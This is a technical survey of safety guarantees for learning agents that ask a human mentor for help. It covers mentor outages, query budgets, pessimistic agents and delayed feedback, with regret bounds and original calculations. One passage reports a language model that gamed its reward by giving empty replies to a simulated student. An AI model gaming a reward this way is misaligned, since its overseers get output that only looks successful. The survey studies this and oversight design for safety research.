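In some environments, no action is safe. If a disaster may strike in any round, even a short hesitation can destroy long-run value, so a sane advisor would have to respond perfectly. *Catastrophe Mitigation Using DRL* relaxes this requirement by letting the advisor lose some value in states marked as dangerous. In its example, someone must assemble a plan of n binary choices while each step carries a risk of catastrophe of order n⁻⁵. The right plan ends the danger, but a wrong one is fatal. The advisor can recognize the right plan but searches for it at random, so on its own it almost certainly fails when n is large. The agent combines the advisor's judgement with its own hypotheses about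 the plan, which gives it a chance of catastrophe of order n^(−1/4). For n = 10,000 that is 10%, omitting constants. This agent also needs the advisor to act in the same round it delegates, so if the advisor were absent, the agent would face the same risk in every round it waited.

### What the guarantees say about an outage

Cohen and Hutter prove that the query probability tends to zero, but they give no rate. Their theorem would still hold if the agent asked in every one of the first trillion rounds. It therefore gives no limit on the number of queries in an outage between two given dates. Even a known rate might not be enough. If the agent asks independently with probability 1/t in round t, an outage from round t to round 2t contains at least one query with probability of about one half, however late it starts. (This is an original calculation.)

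The performance result also gives no information about what happens during an outage. It compares the agent with a mentor who takes over from the same history, so an agent that fell into a trap while the mentor was away would, like the agent in Hell, still meet the standard.

Kosoy's bound is finite, so it gives more to work with. If there are 100 delegations in 100 million rounds, an outage of 10,000 rounds that starts at a random time contains 0.01 of them on average. As with the distance-based algorithms, however, the bound does not say when the delegations occur, and a single outage could contain them all. (This too is an original calculation.)

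Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, obtained a finite bound for a related agent that only imitates its mentor. For each action, this imitator takes the lowest probability that any of its top mentor-models gives, and it asks the mentor with whatever probability is left over. If one model gives braking 70% and coasting 30%, and another gives 40% and 60%, the imitator brakes with probability 40%, coasts with probability 30% and asks with probability 30%. The expected sum of the cubes of its query probabilities, over an infinite run, is at most

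|A|·α⁻³·(24/w + 12),

where |A| is the number of actions, w is the prior weight of the mentor's true policy and α sets how many models count as top models. The chance that the true policy ever drops out of the top set is at most α/w.

An original calculation extends this to outages. For two actions, w = 0.1 and α = 0.001, the sum is at most 5 × 10¹¹. By Hölder's inequality, an outage of n rounds at a random point in a run of T rounds contains at most n(5 × 10¹¹/T)^(1/3) queries on average. For an outage of 1,000 rounds, this bound falls to 0.01 only when the run reaches about 5 × 10²⁶ rounds.

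In practice, the imitator can need far fewer queries than the bound allows. Cohen and colleagues tested it on a simulated travel agency, where the mentor recommends restaurants to three fussy clients who quit if the recommendations stop matching their tastes. The imitator started with about half a million possible mentor policies. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, it asked about 487 questions per run, and no client quit. With equal prior weights, the theorem's bound for this case is about 2 × 10⁵⁰. At the measured average rate, an outage of 1,000 steps at a random time would contain about 15 queries. (The last two figures are original calculations.)

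### Computation and the true model

All these guarantees assume that the truth is among the agent's hypotheses. Cohen and Hutter make this assumption easier to satisfy by allowing very large sets of models, such as every world-model that a computer can simulate, but a larger set leaves less prior weight for the true model. Kosoy's finite list makes the assumption much stronger, because one hypothesis on it must be exactly right about both the environment and the advisor. For the imitator, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda concede that a computational model of a mentor will always differ somewhat from the real one, and leave approximately correct models to later research.

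The pessimistic agent is also impossible to run except with very simple models. Its planning algorithm goes through every possible future until discounting makes later rewards negligible. With two actions, two observations, two rewards, γ = 0.99 and a tolerance of 0.01, it has to look 459 rounds ahead, which gives about 10⁴¹⁴ futures. (This is an original calculation.) In the announcement, Cohen says that a more pessimistic agent needs more observations before it starts to act, and doubts whether an agent pessimistic enough to be clearly safe would be very useful.

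A later post, *Safety cases for Pessimism*, sketches a version that developers could train. An adversary learns a world-model that predicts the lowest rewards it can while still fitting past observations almost as well as the best available model. The agent trains inside this model, where it can try new actions and encounter bad outcomes. The post, which reports no experiments, suggests limiting pessimism to particular questions, such as whether the agent is lying, so that implausible risks elsewhere do not stop the agent from acting.

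Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) apply the pessimistic imitator to language models in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*. Developers often train a language model with reinforcement learning while penalizing departures from a base model that imitates human text. In an unfamiliar situation, an ordinary imitator gives some probability to actions that no human would take, so a reward-seeking agent can take them with little penalty. In one experiment, a model played a teacher and earned reward when a simulated student's replies sounded positive. It learned to say nothing, because an empty reply scored as neutral, and still stayed within its limit on total departure from the base model. A pessimistic imitator avoids this problem because, with high probability, it never gives an action more probability than the trusted human would. An agent that stays close to the imitator is therefore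 at least as close to the human.

The drawback is that the agent sometimes has no action left. In that case, Cohen and colleagues let it "refuse to pick an action" and ask for help if a human is available. Their design therefore specifies what happens when the mentor is absent, which the earlier designs do not. Cohen and colleagues describe the continuing need for human oversight as a possible drawback, and how to approximate the imitator tractably as an open question. Where catastrophe is possible, they hesitate to rely on an ensemble of models unless there is a strong argument that it covers every relevant hypothesis.

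*Safety cases for Pessimism* likewise accepts that the agent "can't act" if the adversary finds a plausible bad ending for every action, and considers this a graceful failure. That is usually true for a chatbot, but a car on a motorway keeps moving when its software selects no action, so inaction is safe there only if the designers have already given the car a safe way to stop.

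## Limited numbers of queries, and answers before or after the action

The agents described so far ask whenever their rules require it, and the theorems bound how often that happens. A supervisor with little time may prefer to fix the number of questions in advance. Research on prediction with limited feedback shows how well a learner can do with k questions in T rounds, and how much better it does if the answers arrive before it acts. Most of these results assume that an action affects only the loss in its own round. Such problems contain no traps, so the results measure how quickly an agent learns but don't show whether it survives.

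### Label-efficient prediction

*Minimizing regret with label-efficient prediction* (Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and Stoltz, 2005) studies a forecaster that has to ask for feedback, a problem it credits to Helmbold and Panizza. In each round the forecaster picks one of N actions, each with a loss between 0 and 1. It sees the losses only if it asks, and only after it has acted. Its regret over T rounds is its total loss minus that of the single action with the lowest total loss. This setup describes a learner with a mentor if each action is a candidate policy, with a loss of 1 whenever the policy disagrees with the mentor.

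The algorithm in Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi's textbook *Prediction, Learning, and Games* (2006) tosses a biased coin to decide when to ask. Every action starts with the same weight, and each round goes as follows:

1. The forecaster picks an action at random, with probabilities proportional to the weights.
2. It tosses a coin that lands heads with probability k/T.
3. On heads, it asks for the losses and multiplies each one by T/k. On tails, it counts every loss as zero.
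4. It multiplies each action's weight by e^(−ηℓ), where ℓ is that action's loss from step 3 and η is the learning rate.

Multiplying by T/k is called importance weighting. If k/T is 0.1, a loss of 1 counts as 10 in the 10% of rounds where the forecaster asks and as 0 in the others, which averages out to 1. The estimates are therefore unbiased, or right on average.

### Why late answers give regret of order T/√k

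Unbiased estimates can still be noisy. An estimate that equals T/k with probability k/T, and 0 otherwise, has an average square of T/k. Over T rounds these squares add up to T²/k, so an action's estimated total typically differs from its true total by about T/√k, the square root of that sum. The forecaster cannot reliably tell apart two actions whose true totals differ by less than this, and choosing the wrong one can make its own total worse by that much.

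The textbook's proof makes this exact. Expected regret is at most

ηT²/(2k) + (ln N)/η.

The first term comes from the noise and grows with the learning rate η. The second arises because the forecaster starts with no preference among N actions, and it shrinks as η grows. Setting η = √(2k ln N)/T makes the two terms equal and gives a bound of T√(2 ln N/k).

No other way of using the labels gives a better rate in the worst case. Suppose one of two actions is right slightly more often than the other, with probability ½ + 1/(4√k) in each round. After k labels, any forecaster still has at least a 28% chance of choosing the wrong action, and each wrong choice adds 1/(2√k) to its expected regret. Its expected regret over T rounds is therefore at least 0.14T/√k. For a million rounds and 100,000 labels, the best achievable worst-case regret with two actions lies between about 440 and 3,720.

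Regret is much lower, of order T/k apart from logarithms, if one of the actions never errs. In the same example, that is 10. A learner that imitates a mentor meets this condition if its candidate policies include the mentor's. The first reduction of Plaut and colleagues multiplies a learner's k-round bound by T/k. This gives both rates, since a typical bound of √k becomes T/√k and a constant bound becomes T/k.

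### Best-action queries

In *Online Learning with Sublinear Best-Action Queries* (Russo, Celli and colleagues, 2024), the learner may query an oracle before acting in up to k rounds. The oracle tells it which action will have the lowest loss in that round, and the learner can then take that action. The paper's example is a platform that automatically decides whether to flag posts as harmful, but can send k of them to human reviewers.

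If the learner sees every action's loss after every round, the best achievable regret is of order min(√T, T/k). If it sees losses only in the rounds where it asked, the best achievable regret is of order min(T/√k, T²/k²). Russo and colleagues prove matching lower bounds for both. The table gives the values for a million rounds (T) and 100,000 questions (k), leaving out constants, logarithms and the number of actions. Its last two rows come from a later paper, described below.

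| What the learner sees after acting | Without advance answers | With k advance answers |
|---|---|---|
| All losses, in query rounds only | T/√k ≈ 3,162 | T²/k² = 100 |
| All losses, in every round | √T = 1,000 | T/k = 10 |
| Only its own loss, independent actions | √T = 1,000 | T/k = 10 |
| Only its own loss, correlated actions | √T = 1,000 | √(T − k) ≈ 949 |

The top row shows the effect of timing alone. Both learners see all the losses in about 100,000 rounds, but one finds out the best action before it acts, which reduces its regret by a factor of about 32. Advance answers improve the rate only when the budget exceeds about 10,000 questions in the top row, or about 1,000 in the row below it.

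The proof that answers in a tenth of the rounds can remove 97% of the regret weighs the loss avoided by asking the oracle against the loss added by learning fast. Let G be the best fixed action's total loss minus the total loss from taking the best action in every round. The learner asks in randomly chosen rounds, which on average contain a share k/T of this gap, so in those rounds it beats the best fixed action by an average total of (k/T)G.

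In the other rounds the learner uses exponential weights, as above, which add about ηG + (ln N)/η to its regret when it sees every loss. With η = k/T, the reduction in regret from querying the oracle exactly cancels ηG, however large G is, and leaves (T/k) ln N. When the learner sees losses only in query rounds, importance weighting multiplies the ηG term by T/k. Then η has to fall to k²/T² for the terms to cancel, which leaves (T²/k²) ln N.

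### Less feedback and unreliable answers

A learner often sees only the result of the action it took. *Multi-Armed Bandits With Best-Action Queries* (Bacchiocchi, Castiglioni and colleagues, 2026) determines how much advance answers reduce regret in that case. If the rewards of different actions are independent of each other, k queries still reduce regret to T/k. If the rewards are correlated, the queries are almost useless, as the last row of the table shows. In the example behind this result, two actions are each the best in half of all rounds, and one is slightly better on average. The oracle's answer helps in the round when the learner asks, but its distribution is the same whichever action is better on average, so the learner learns nothing from it about how to act in rounds when it cannot ask.

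Di Gregorio, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Online Convex Optimization with Sublinear Noisy Probes*, weaken the oracle instead. Their learner may only ask which of two options will do better in the coming round, and the answer is wrong with probability p. With N actions and full feedback, regret is at most of order (T ln N)/(k|1 − 2p|). An error rate of 10% raises this bound by a quarter, and one of 45% raises it tenfold. The learner does not need to know p, because it tracks whether following the answers or doing the opposite has worked better. An oracle that is always wrong is therefore as useful as one that is always right.

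This result also depends on the adversary not knowing when the learner will ask questions. An adversary who knew could make all options equally good in those rounds, which would make the answers useless and raise regret to √(T − k).

### How a mentor differs from a best-action oracle

A best-action oracle knows what will happen in the current round, whereas a mentor with a fixed policy applies the same rule every time. For example, a mentor might always take the bridge because it is usually faster, even on a morning when an oracle would know that it is jammed.

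This difference accounts for most of the oracle's value. With independent rewards, Bacchiocchi and colleagues show that each query is worth the expected reward of the round's best action minus that of the best fixed action. If two actions each succeed half the time, independently, at least one of them succeeds in three quarters of rounds, so each query is worth a quarter of a success. A budget of 100,000 queries is then worth 25,000 successes, far more than the learner's regret of about 1,000. (The total is an original calculation.)

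When the mentor is also the standard of comparison, copying its answer can bring regret in that round to zero but no lower. A learner that asks at random and copies each answer therefore avoids a share k/T of its mistakes and no more. In the example above, imitation from late answers alone leads to about 10 mistakes in a million rounds. Prompt answers to the same 100,000 questions would reduce that to 9. (This is an original calculation. It uses the fact that the learner's proposal in a round does not depend on that round's coin.)

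Prompt answers from a mentor are thus worth little at random times. In Heaven or Hell, where only the first action matters, an agent that asks with probability 0.1 in each round misses the decisive one 90% of the time. Its expected regret over a million rounds is 450,000, compared with zero if it asks at the start. (This too is an original calculation.)

A human supervisor may fall somewhere between a mentor and an oracle. A supervisor who can see that the bridge is jammed, when the agent's sensors can't detect it, may do better than any policy available to the agent. In that case, no policy on the agent's list always matches the supervisor, so the T/k rate for imitation no longer applies.

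### Choosing when to ask

In selective sampling, the probability of requesting a label depends on how uncertain the learner is. The forecaster in *Adaptive Selective Sampling for Online Prediction with Experts* (2023) makes yes-or-no predictions by weighting the advice of many experts. It requests labels often when the weighted experts are evenly split and rarely when they agree. It divides each observed loss by the probability of requesting a label in that round, which keeps its loss estimates unbiased. In simulations with 225 experts and 50,000 rounds, its regret was only slightly higher than that of a forecaster that received every label, although it requested far fewer.

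If the best expert beats the others by an average margin Δ, this forecaster needs about √T/Δ² labels over T rounds. With a margin of 0.1 and a million rounds, that is 100,000 labels. In the worst case it has to query in a constant share of all rounds, because no method can keep regret at √T with fewer queries. The probability of querying also has to stay above zero. If a learner never queries when it is confident, it gets no labels from those rounds, and weighting the labels it does have cannot replace them.

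"Knows what it knows" learning, which Li, Littman and Walsh introduced in 2008, has a stricter requirement. In every round, the learner must either make a prediction or say "I don't know", in which case it sees the answer. With high probability, all its predictions over the whole run must be within a set tolerance of the correct answer. The aim is to limit the number of times it says "I don't know".

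This can take many more questions than ordinary learning. Suppose a braking distance has 1,000 possible values, and the learner predicts only when all the remaining candidates agree. Each "I don't know" may rule out just one candidate, so it may need 999 of them. A learner that always goes with the majority makes at most nine mistakes, because each mistake rules out at least half the candidates. Allowing even one mistake helps a great deal. Let the learner go with the majority whenever fewer than 32 candidates disagree. Every "I don't know" then rules out at least 32 candidates, and a mistake leaves at most 31, so it says "I don't know" at most 61 times. (These are original calculations. Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum studied the general trade-off in 2010.)

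*Teaching on a Budget* (Torrey and Taylor, 2013) studies budgeted action advice, in which a trained agent can tell a student agent what to do a limited number of times and chooses when to do so. The teacher can give all its advice at the start, or save it for important states, where its estimated values for the best and worst actions are far apart. It can also have the student announce each intended action, and step in only if that action is wrong and the state is important. In experiments with Pac-Man and Mountain Car, a simulated driving task, the same amount of advice had different effects depending on when the teacher gave it. Correcting announced mistakes uses no advice when the student is already right, but it is the most sensitive to delay, because the correction has to arrive between the announcement and the action.

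### Questions with a price

In some models, each question adds to the learner's loss, but the number of questions is unlimited. In *Fast Rates for Online Prediction with Abstention* (2020), a forecaster can decline to predict for a loss of c, while a mistake incurs a loss of 1. If c is below ½, declining incurs less loss on average than guessing blindly, and regret with N experts is about (ln N)/(1 − 2c), however long the run. With 100 experts, a million rounds and c = 0.4, regret is about 23, compared with about 2,100 for a forecaster that must always predict. These figures are original calculations that omit constant factors. The forecaster achieves this lower regret because it can always decline, which not every machine can do.

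A learner that is penalized for each question may stop asking too soon. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) considers a language model whose answers either go straight to the user or wait for an expert's review. The system finds out whether an answer was right only if it sends the answer for review. If the model does well in a few early reviews by luck, a system that relies on the average accuracy stops sending similar answers and never discovers its error. Saketos and colleagues therefore use the lowest accuracy consistent with the evidence, so the system keeps asking until it has good reason to stop. With K levels of confidence, their algorithm's worst-case regret is of order √(KT), ignoring logarithmic factors. The only harm from late reviews in this model is a fixed penalty per round, because the question waits in the queue.

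Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026), in *A Query Is Not a Commitment*, found a similar problem when the learner must also work out how to use the answers. For example, a weather model that always forecasts too high is valuable once the learner learns to subtract the error. Until then, its forecasts look poor, and the learner may stop querying it. When their algorithm judges an expert, it allows for the fact that it is still learning how to correct that expert's answers. Its regret is of order √T log T.

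Both models combine errors and fees into a single cost. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) objects to treating such choices as a standard bandit problem, in which every action has one reward, because part of the benefit of asking a question is making better decisions later.

### When the budget runs out

The methods differ in what remains once the agent has used its last question:

| Way of asking | When the answer has to arrive | What the agent does without further answers |
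|---|---|---|
| Random asking | After the action is soon enough | Keeps using its last weights |
| Selective sampling | After the action is soon enough | Keeps its last weights, even where the experts are still split |
| "Knows what it knows" | Before the action, unless the agent can decline to act | Has to guess, so the accuracy guarantee ends |
| Budgeted advice | Before the action | Goes on learning by trial and error |
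| Distance test of Plaut and colleagues | Before the action | Acts in unfamiliar states without help |

With random asking, running out early does little harm. A coin that lands heads with probability 0.1 produces 100,000 questions in a million rounds on average, with a standard deviation of 300. About half of all runs would therefore exceed a hard cap of 100,000, but usually by only a few hundred questions. A run that would have gone over by 300 asks its last question about 3,000 rounds before the end. (These are original calculations.)

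The learner can also avoid the problem by lowering its probability of asking from k/T to (k − √(2k ln(4/δ)))/T, as the textbook does. This keeps the number of questions within the cap with probability at least 1 − δ. For δ = 0.01, the learner gives up only about 1,100 questions out of 100,000, but 35 out of 100. When the learner sees every loss, Russo and colleagues draw exactly k rounds at random before the run begins.

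These remedies work because the coin tosses do not depend on the environment. The number of safety queries does, and the theorems of Plaut and colleagues limit only its average. Suppose an agent asks 100,000 questions on average and the cap is 110,000. If a coin decides when to ask, the cap is 33 standard deviations away and the agent will practically never reach it. If unfamiliar states decide, the average alone shows only that the chance of reaching the cap is at most 91%, by Markov's inequality. Lowering that bound to 1% would take a cap of ten million questions, ten times the number of rounds in the run. (These figures are an original calculation.)

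## Late answers as training data: regret under delayed feedback

The proofs for random asking allow the mentor to answer after the agent acts, but they assume that the answer comes before the next round. Research on delayed feedback studies what a learner loses when the answer takes longer. In this research, a delay of Δ means that the feedback on round t arrives at the end of round t + Δ, so a delay of zero means just after the action. From here on, Δ has this meaning for training answers, and the agent acts Δ + 1 times, including in round t, before it gets the answer.

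### Interleaved copies

In 2002, Weinberger and Ordentlich showed how to turn a learner built for immediate feedback into one that tolerates a fixed delay of Δ rounds, by running Δ + 1 copies of the learner in rotation. If Δ is 2, the first copy handles rounds 1, 4, 7 and so on, the second handles rounds 2, 5 and 8, and the third handles rounds 3, 6 and 9. Feedback on round 1 arrives at the end of round 3, before the first copy acts again in round 4, so each copy always has the feedback from its previous round when it next acts.

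Each copy plays T/(Δ + 1) rounds. If the original learner's regret over T rounds is at most f(T), the copies together have regret at most (Δ + 1) · f(T/(Δ + 1)). For a learner with regret √T, this bound is √((Δ + 1)T). With a delay of 99 over a million rounds, each of 100 copies plays 10,000 rounds and has regret of about 100. Their total regret is about 10,000, compared with 1,000 with prompt feedback.

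Korotin, V'yugin and Burnaev (2019), in *Adaptive Hedging under Delayed Feedback*, object that each copy learns from only part of the data and never shares what it learns. In the worst case, however, no other method does better if the feedback reveals every action's loss. An adversary can keep the losses constant for blocks of Δ + 1 rounds, so the learner finds out nothing about a block until it is over. With blocks of 100 rounds, a million rounds amount to a game of 10,000 rounds in which every loss is multiplied by 100. The unavoidable regret of about 100 in a 10,000-round game therefore becomes about 10,000.

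Joulani, György and Szepesvári (2013), in *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback*, extended the method to delays that vary. Their algorithm uses any copy that is not waiting for feedback, and creates a new one if all of them are waiting. It therefore needs one more copy than the largest number of results pending at once. If the delays are random and independent with mean μ, that largest number is on average at most μ + 2 ln T + 2√(μ ln T) + 1. For a mean delay of 50 and a million rounds, this is about 131, even if a few delays are extremely long. (The figure is an original calculation.)

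### Why delay sometimes multiplies regret and sometimes adds to it

The adversary's blocks work because feedback on one block doesn't help the learner predict the next. In a stochastic problem, each action's losses come from a fixed distribution, so old feedback is as informative as new feedback, and delay only puts the learner a few observations behind. Joulani and colleagues conclude that delay multiplies regret in adversarial problems but only adds to it in stochastic ones.

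Their algorithm for the stochastic case needs just one copy of the learner and a queue of results for each action:

1. The learner asks to try an action.
2. If that action's queue holds an unused result, the learner receives it immediately and asks for its next action. Nothing happens in the real environment.
3. If the queue is empty, the algorithm takes the action in the real environment, round after round, until a result for it arrives.

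The learner can work as if there were no delay, because results for the same action are interchangeable. The only harm is that the algorithm repeats some actions while it waits, each at most as many times as that action has results pending. If one of two actions is worse by 0.1 and the delay is 100 rounds, this adds at most 10 to the regret, however long the run.

*Online Learning with Local Permutations and Delayed Feedback* (Shamir and Szlak, 2017) studies a setting between these extremes. An adversary chooses the losses, but the learner may shuffle the rounds in advance, moving each by up to M places. Within a shuffled block, a loss from 100 rounds ago is on average as informative as the current one. When M is at least the delay Δ, regret over T rounds is of order √(T(Δ²/M + 1)). With a million rounds and a delay of 100, that is about 10,000 for M = 100 and 1,400 for M = 10,000. If M is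 less than a third of the delay, shuffling does not improve the worst-case rate.

A designer may not know whether the learner will face a stochastic or an adversarial problem. *Improved Best-of-Both-Worlds Regret for Bandits with Delayed Feedback* (Schlisselberg, Lancewicki and colleagues, 2025) gives an algorithm that handles both in the bandit setting, where the learner sees only the loss of the action it took. The algorithm first treats the problem as stochastic and gradually sets aside actions that look bad. It still tries those actions occasionally, and switches to an adversarial method if their losses change too much. Its regret matches the known lower bounds in both cases, up to logarithmic factors.

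In the stochastic case, Schlisselberg and colleagues also tighten the bound on the regret that delay adds. The earlier bound, from Joulani and colleagues, multiplies the number of pending results by the sum of all the actions' shortfalls, while the newer one multiplies it by their average. With 100 results pending and ten actions, nine of which are worse than the best by 0.1, the bound on the added regret falls from 90 to 9.

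### Bounds in the total delay

If delays vary, a bound based on the longest one can be far too pessimistic. Better bounds depend on the total delay D, the sum of the individual delays. They hold for learners that keep a single set of weights and update it whenever feedback arrives.

*Learning Adversarial Markov Decision Processes with Delayed Feedback* (Lancewicki, Rosenberg and Mansour, 2020) borrows a proof technique from György and Joulani that shows why regret depends on the sum of the delays, D. Consider a hypothetical learner that uses exponential weights and sees each loss one round early. With N actions and a learning rate of η, its regret is at most (ln N)/η. The real learner's weights differ from the hypothetical learner's only by the losses that have not yet arrived, and each missing loss adds at most about η to the real learner's regret in a round. A loss that arrives after a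 delay of d is missing in d + 1 rounds, so over T rounds the missing losses add at most about η(T + D). Choosing η to balance the two terms gives regret of order √((T + D) ln N).

With the best learning rate, the version in Korotin and colleagues gives a bound of √((T/2 + D) ln N). This is useful for a mentor who is away for a while. Suppose a learner with 100 candidate policies gets prompt feedback for a million rounds, except during an outage of 1,000 rounds, after which all the missing feedback arrives at once. The total delay is about 500,000, and the bound rises from about 1,520 to 2,150. Interleaving enough copies for the longest delay would give a bound of about 48,000. (These are original calculations.)

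For adversarial bandits, interleaved copies give regret of order √(N(Δ + 1)T), in which the delay multiplies the number of actions. Cesa-Bianchi and other colleagues showed in 2016 that this multiplication is avoidable when the delay is fixed, and Zimmert and Seldin showed the same in 2020 for varying delays that the learner does not know in advance. The best possible regret is of order √(NT) + √(D ln N). Ignoring constants, for 100 actions, a delay of 100 and a million rounds, that is about 31,000, compared with about 100,000 for the copies.

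Some of these algorithms also ignore answers that take too long, which is sometimes the best choice if only the sum of the losses matters. Skipping a round adds at most 1 to the regret, whereas an answer that arrives half a million rounds late would add about 700 to the √D term if it were the only late one.

### Delayed feedback over episodes

In an episodic decision process, the agent plays K episodes of H steps each. Every episode begins in the same state, so actions affect later states only within their own episode. Lancewicki and colleagues assume that the agent always sees its current state, but learns the costs of episode k, and in some versions what happened in it, only after a delay of dₖ episodes. Seeing the state late is a different, harder problem. One of their examples is a robot that carries out a policy while a more powerful computer elsewhere receives the data late and improves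 the policy.

When the feedback includes the cost of every action, their algorithms achieve regret of order √(K + D), apart from factors that depend on the size of the problem. If feedback on each of 10,000 episodes arrives three episodes late, D is 30,000 and the bound is twice what it would be without delay. When the agent sees only the costs it incurred, their general bound is of order (K + D)^(2/3).

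*Introducing Feedback Delays to Non-Delayed Adversarial MDPs* (Kulkarni, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) improves this second bound to √(SAK) + √D for S states and A actions, again apart from factors that depend on episode length. It is the first bound with the best possible dependence on S, A, K and D. Earlier bounds with √K and √D grew in proportion to S rather than √S.

Their algorithm introduces delays even when the environment has none. To evaluate the policy it used in episode k, it has to estimate how often that policy visits each state. Past episodes are a poor guide because other policies produced them, and repeating the same policy for many episodes would slow learning. The algorithm therefore keeps changing its policy and makes the estimate from later episodes, randomly rejecting some so that the rest look as if the old policy had produced them. Each evaluation arrives late, but the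 added regret is of the same order as the estimation error the algorithm would have anyway.

### Keeping track of open questions

The bounds so far assume that the learner can keep every unanswered question until the answer comes. A robot may have to store a recording for each one, and its memory is limited. *Capacity-Constrained Online Learning with Delays* (Ryabchenko, Attias and Roy, 2025) studies a learner that can track at most C rounds at once and loses the feedback on any round it isn't tracking.

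If the delay is fixed and each answer reveals every action's loss, a constant number of slots is enough to match the best regret with unlimited tracking, to within a constant factor. In an original sketch of the argument, two learners take alternate blocks of Δ + 1 rounds. Each learner keeps its weights fixed within a block and tracks one randomly chosen round, whose losses on average equal the block's average losses. The answer arrives by the end of the next block, before the same learner plays again, so two slots are enough. The learners' combined regret is about √(2(Δ + 1)T), or 1.4 times the bound for tracking everything.

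With varying delays, about log T slots are enough if the learner knows each delay in advance. They are also enough if it can abandon a question and knows the longest possible delay, although its regret then increases by roughly that delay. A learner that neither knows each delay in advance nor can abandon a question may need up to about √T slots. *Capacity-Constrained Online Convex Optimization with Delayed Feedback* (Ryabchenko, Attias and Roy, 2026) extends the analysis to continuous decisions, where on the order of log T slots are again enough if each answer shows the direction in which the decision should have changed.

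*Capacity-Constrained Delayed Feedback for Online Conformal Risk Control* (2026) studies methods that adjust a threshold to keep a long-run error rate near a chosen level. It points out that intermittent feedback, which arrives immediately or never, corresponds to having a single slot. It also notes that the earlier work on limited tracking bounds regret without guaranteeing any level of risk.

A learner that stops waiting may also end up with a biased sample. *Delay Complexity Dimension* (Gaikwad, 2026) considers a fixed set of examples whose labels count only if they arrive within a time limit. If 60% arrive in time and the delay is unrelated to the label, 10,000 examples are worth about 6,000, and obtaining 1,000 randomly chosen labels without delay raises this to 7,000. If the delay is related to the label, the labels that arrive in time can mislead the learner. For example, if a mentor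 approved "drive on" instantly but thought longer before answering "brake", a learner with a short time limit would see too few cases of braking.

### Late answers for a class of finite Littlestone dimension

There are few published results on delayed classification with finite Littlestone dimension. The closest recent one is in *Hierarchical Domain Generalization* (2026), where a learner sees the correct labels one level at a time. The learner keeps a list of the hypotheses that fit all labels so far, and predicts the label that would leave a list with the larger Littlestone dimension. Each level that contains a mistake lowers the list's dimension by at least one, so for a class of dimension d, the learner makes mistakes on at most d levels.

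The same argument works for delayed answers. After a mistake, the learner may make up to Δ more before the first answer arrives and lowers the dimension. It therefore makes at most d(Δ + 1) mistakes in total, the same bound that interleaved copies give, but with a single learner. An adversary can force half as many by showing each critical state Δ + 1 times in a row and choosing its correct label at random. In the worst case, the delay therefore does multiply the number of mistakes. (Both bounds are original calculations.)

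This relatively mild penalty depends on the mentor showing the correct action. *Bounds on the price of feedback for mistake-bounded online learning* (2024) considers a learner that must classify r inputs before it gets any feedback, and then finds out only whether all its answers were right. With two possible labels, the known bounds grow roughly as 2ʳ. For ten inputs, the factor is about 1,000, compared with 10 if the learner were told the correct labels.

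### Training queries with a slow mentor

These results let us extend the guarantee of Plaut and colleagues to training answers that arrive late. Everything in this subsection is our own calculation from their theorems and assumes that the mentor still answers every safety query before the agent acts.

The agent asks a training query with probability k/T in each round, so on average about Δk/T answers are pending at once. Suppose first that the agent interleaves that many copies of its learner plus one. Each copy makes at most d mistakes in the rounds with training queries, and each of those rounds represents T/k rounds of the run. The bound on the expected number of mistakes therefore rises from (T/k)d to

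(T/k)(1 + Δk/T)d = (T/k + Δ)d.

This is slightly too optimistic, because the number of copies must cover the peak number of pending answers, not the average. If k/T is 0.1 and the delay is 10, one answer is pending on average, but over a million rounds the peak is probably seven. The agent would then need eight copies, and the bound would be 80d rather than 20d. In general, the peak adds logarithmic factors.

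A single learner of the kind described above achieves the bound without those factors. Starting from any moment, the expected number of mistakes until one happens in a round with a training query is at most T/k, because each mistake has probability k/T of falling in such a round, independently of the proposal. Up to Δ further mistakes can follow before the answer arrives, and the dimension then falls by at least one. This can happen at most d times, so the expected total is at most (T/k + Δ)d.

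Delay matters little when it is much shorter than T/k, the average gap between training queries. A learner that asks rarely usually receives each answer before asking its next question, whereas one that asks every round always has Δ answers pending.

Each mistake in a familiar state adds a risk of at most Lε, so the total added risk is at most Lε(T/k + Δ)d. With the journal paper's settings, the T/k term is of order T^(−1/(2n+2)), as before, and the delay term is of order ΔT^(−1/(n+1)). The total still approaches zero as T grows if Δ grows more slowly than T^(1/(n+1)). For a million rounds and two-dimensional states, T/k is 10, ε is 0.01 and the threshold for Δ is near 100. The table gives the bounds for L = 1 and d = 1.

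| Delay Δ | Answers pending on average | Expected mistakes, at most | Total added risk, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 1 | 20 | 0.20 |
| 50 | 5 | 60 | 0.60 |
| 90 | 9 | 100 | 1.00 |

A delay of 10 doubles the bound on added risk, and a delay of 90 or more makes it vacuous. The bound on reward regret also roughly doubles at a delay of 10, because it is T times the bound on added risk, plus a smaller term for the mistakes themselves. The number of safety queries hardly changes, because the ten extra mistakes can cause at most ten more queries.

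These delays are short in real time. If an agent acts once per second and its mentor replies after an hour, Δ is 3,600. T^(1/3) reaches 3,600 only after about 47 billion rounds, or nearly 1,500 years.

A smaller familiarity radius would help because each mistake would do less harm, but the agent would ask more safety queries. Their number grows as 1/εⁿ, so ε has to shrink more slowly than T^(−1/n) for the agent to become self-sufficient. With the best choice of ε, the agent can tolerate any delay that grows more slowly than T^(1/n). For two-dimensional states, this raises the threshold for a million rounds from a delay of about 100 rounds to about 1,000, and a one-hour delay would be at the threshold in a run of 150 days. Near the threshold, however, the agent asks safety queries in a large share of rounds, and the mentor has to answer each of them immediately.

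### Errors made before the answer comes

The regret bounds for delayed feedback, like the results on limited queries, apply to problems without traps. Even in the episodic problems, a mistake can affect at most the rest of that episode. The learner can therefore be wrong in all Δ rounds before feedback arrives and still recover.

If mistakes can be irreparable, a delay that adds little to regret can still make catastrophe likely, because the learner's overall chance of survival is the product of its chances at each step. Late answers may teach the learner to avoid such mistakes, but it can use them only if it has survived.

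The timing makes this worse, because a learner with delayed feedback takes its first Δ + 1 actions without any feedback. In Heaven or Hell, an algorithm that skips very late answers could skip the answer about the decisive first action, and the skipped round would add at most 1 to its regret bound.

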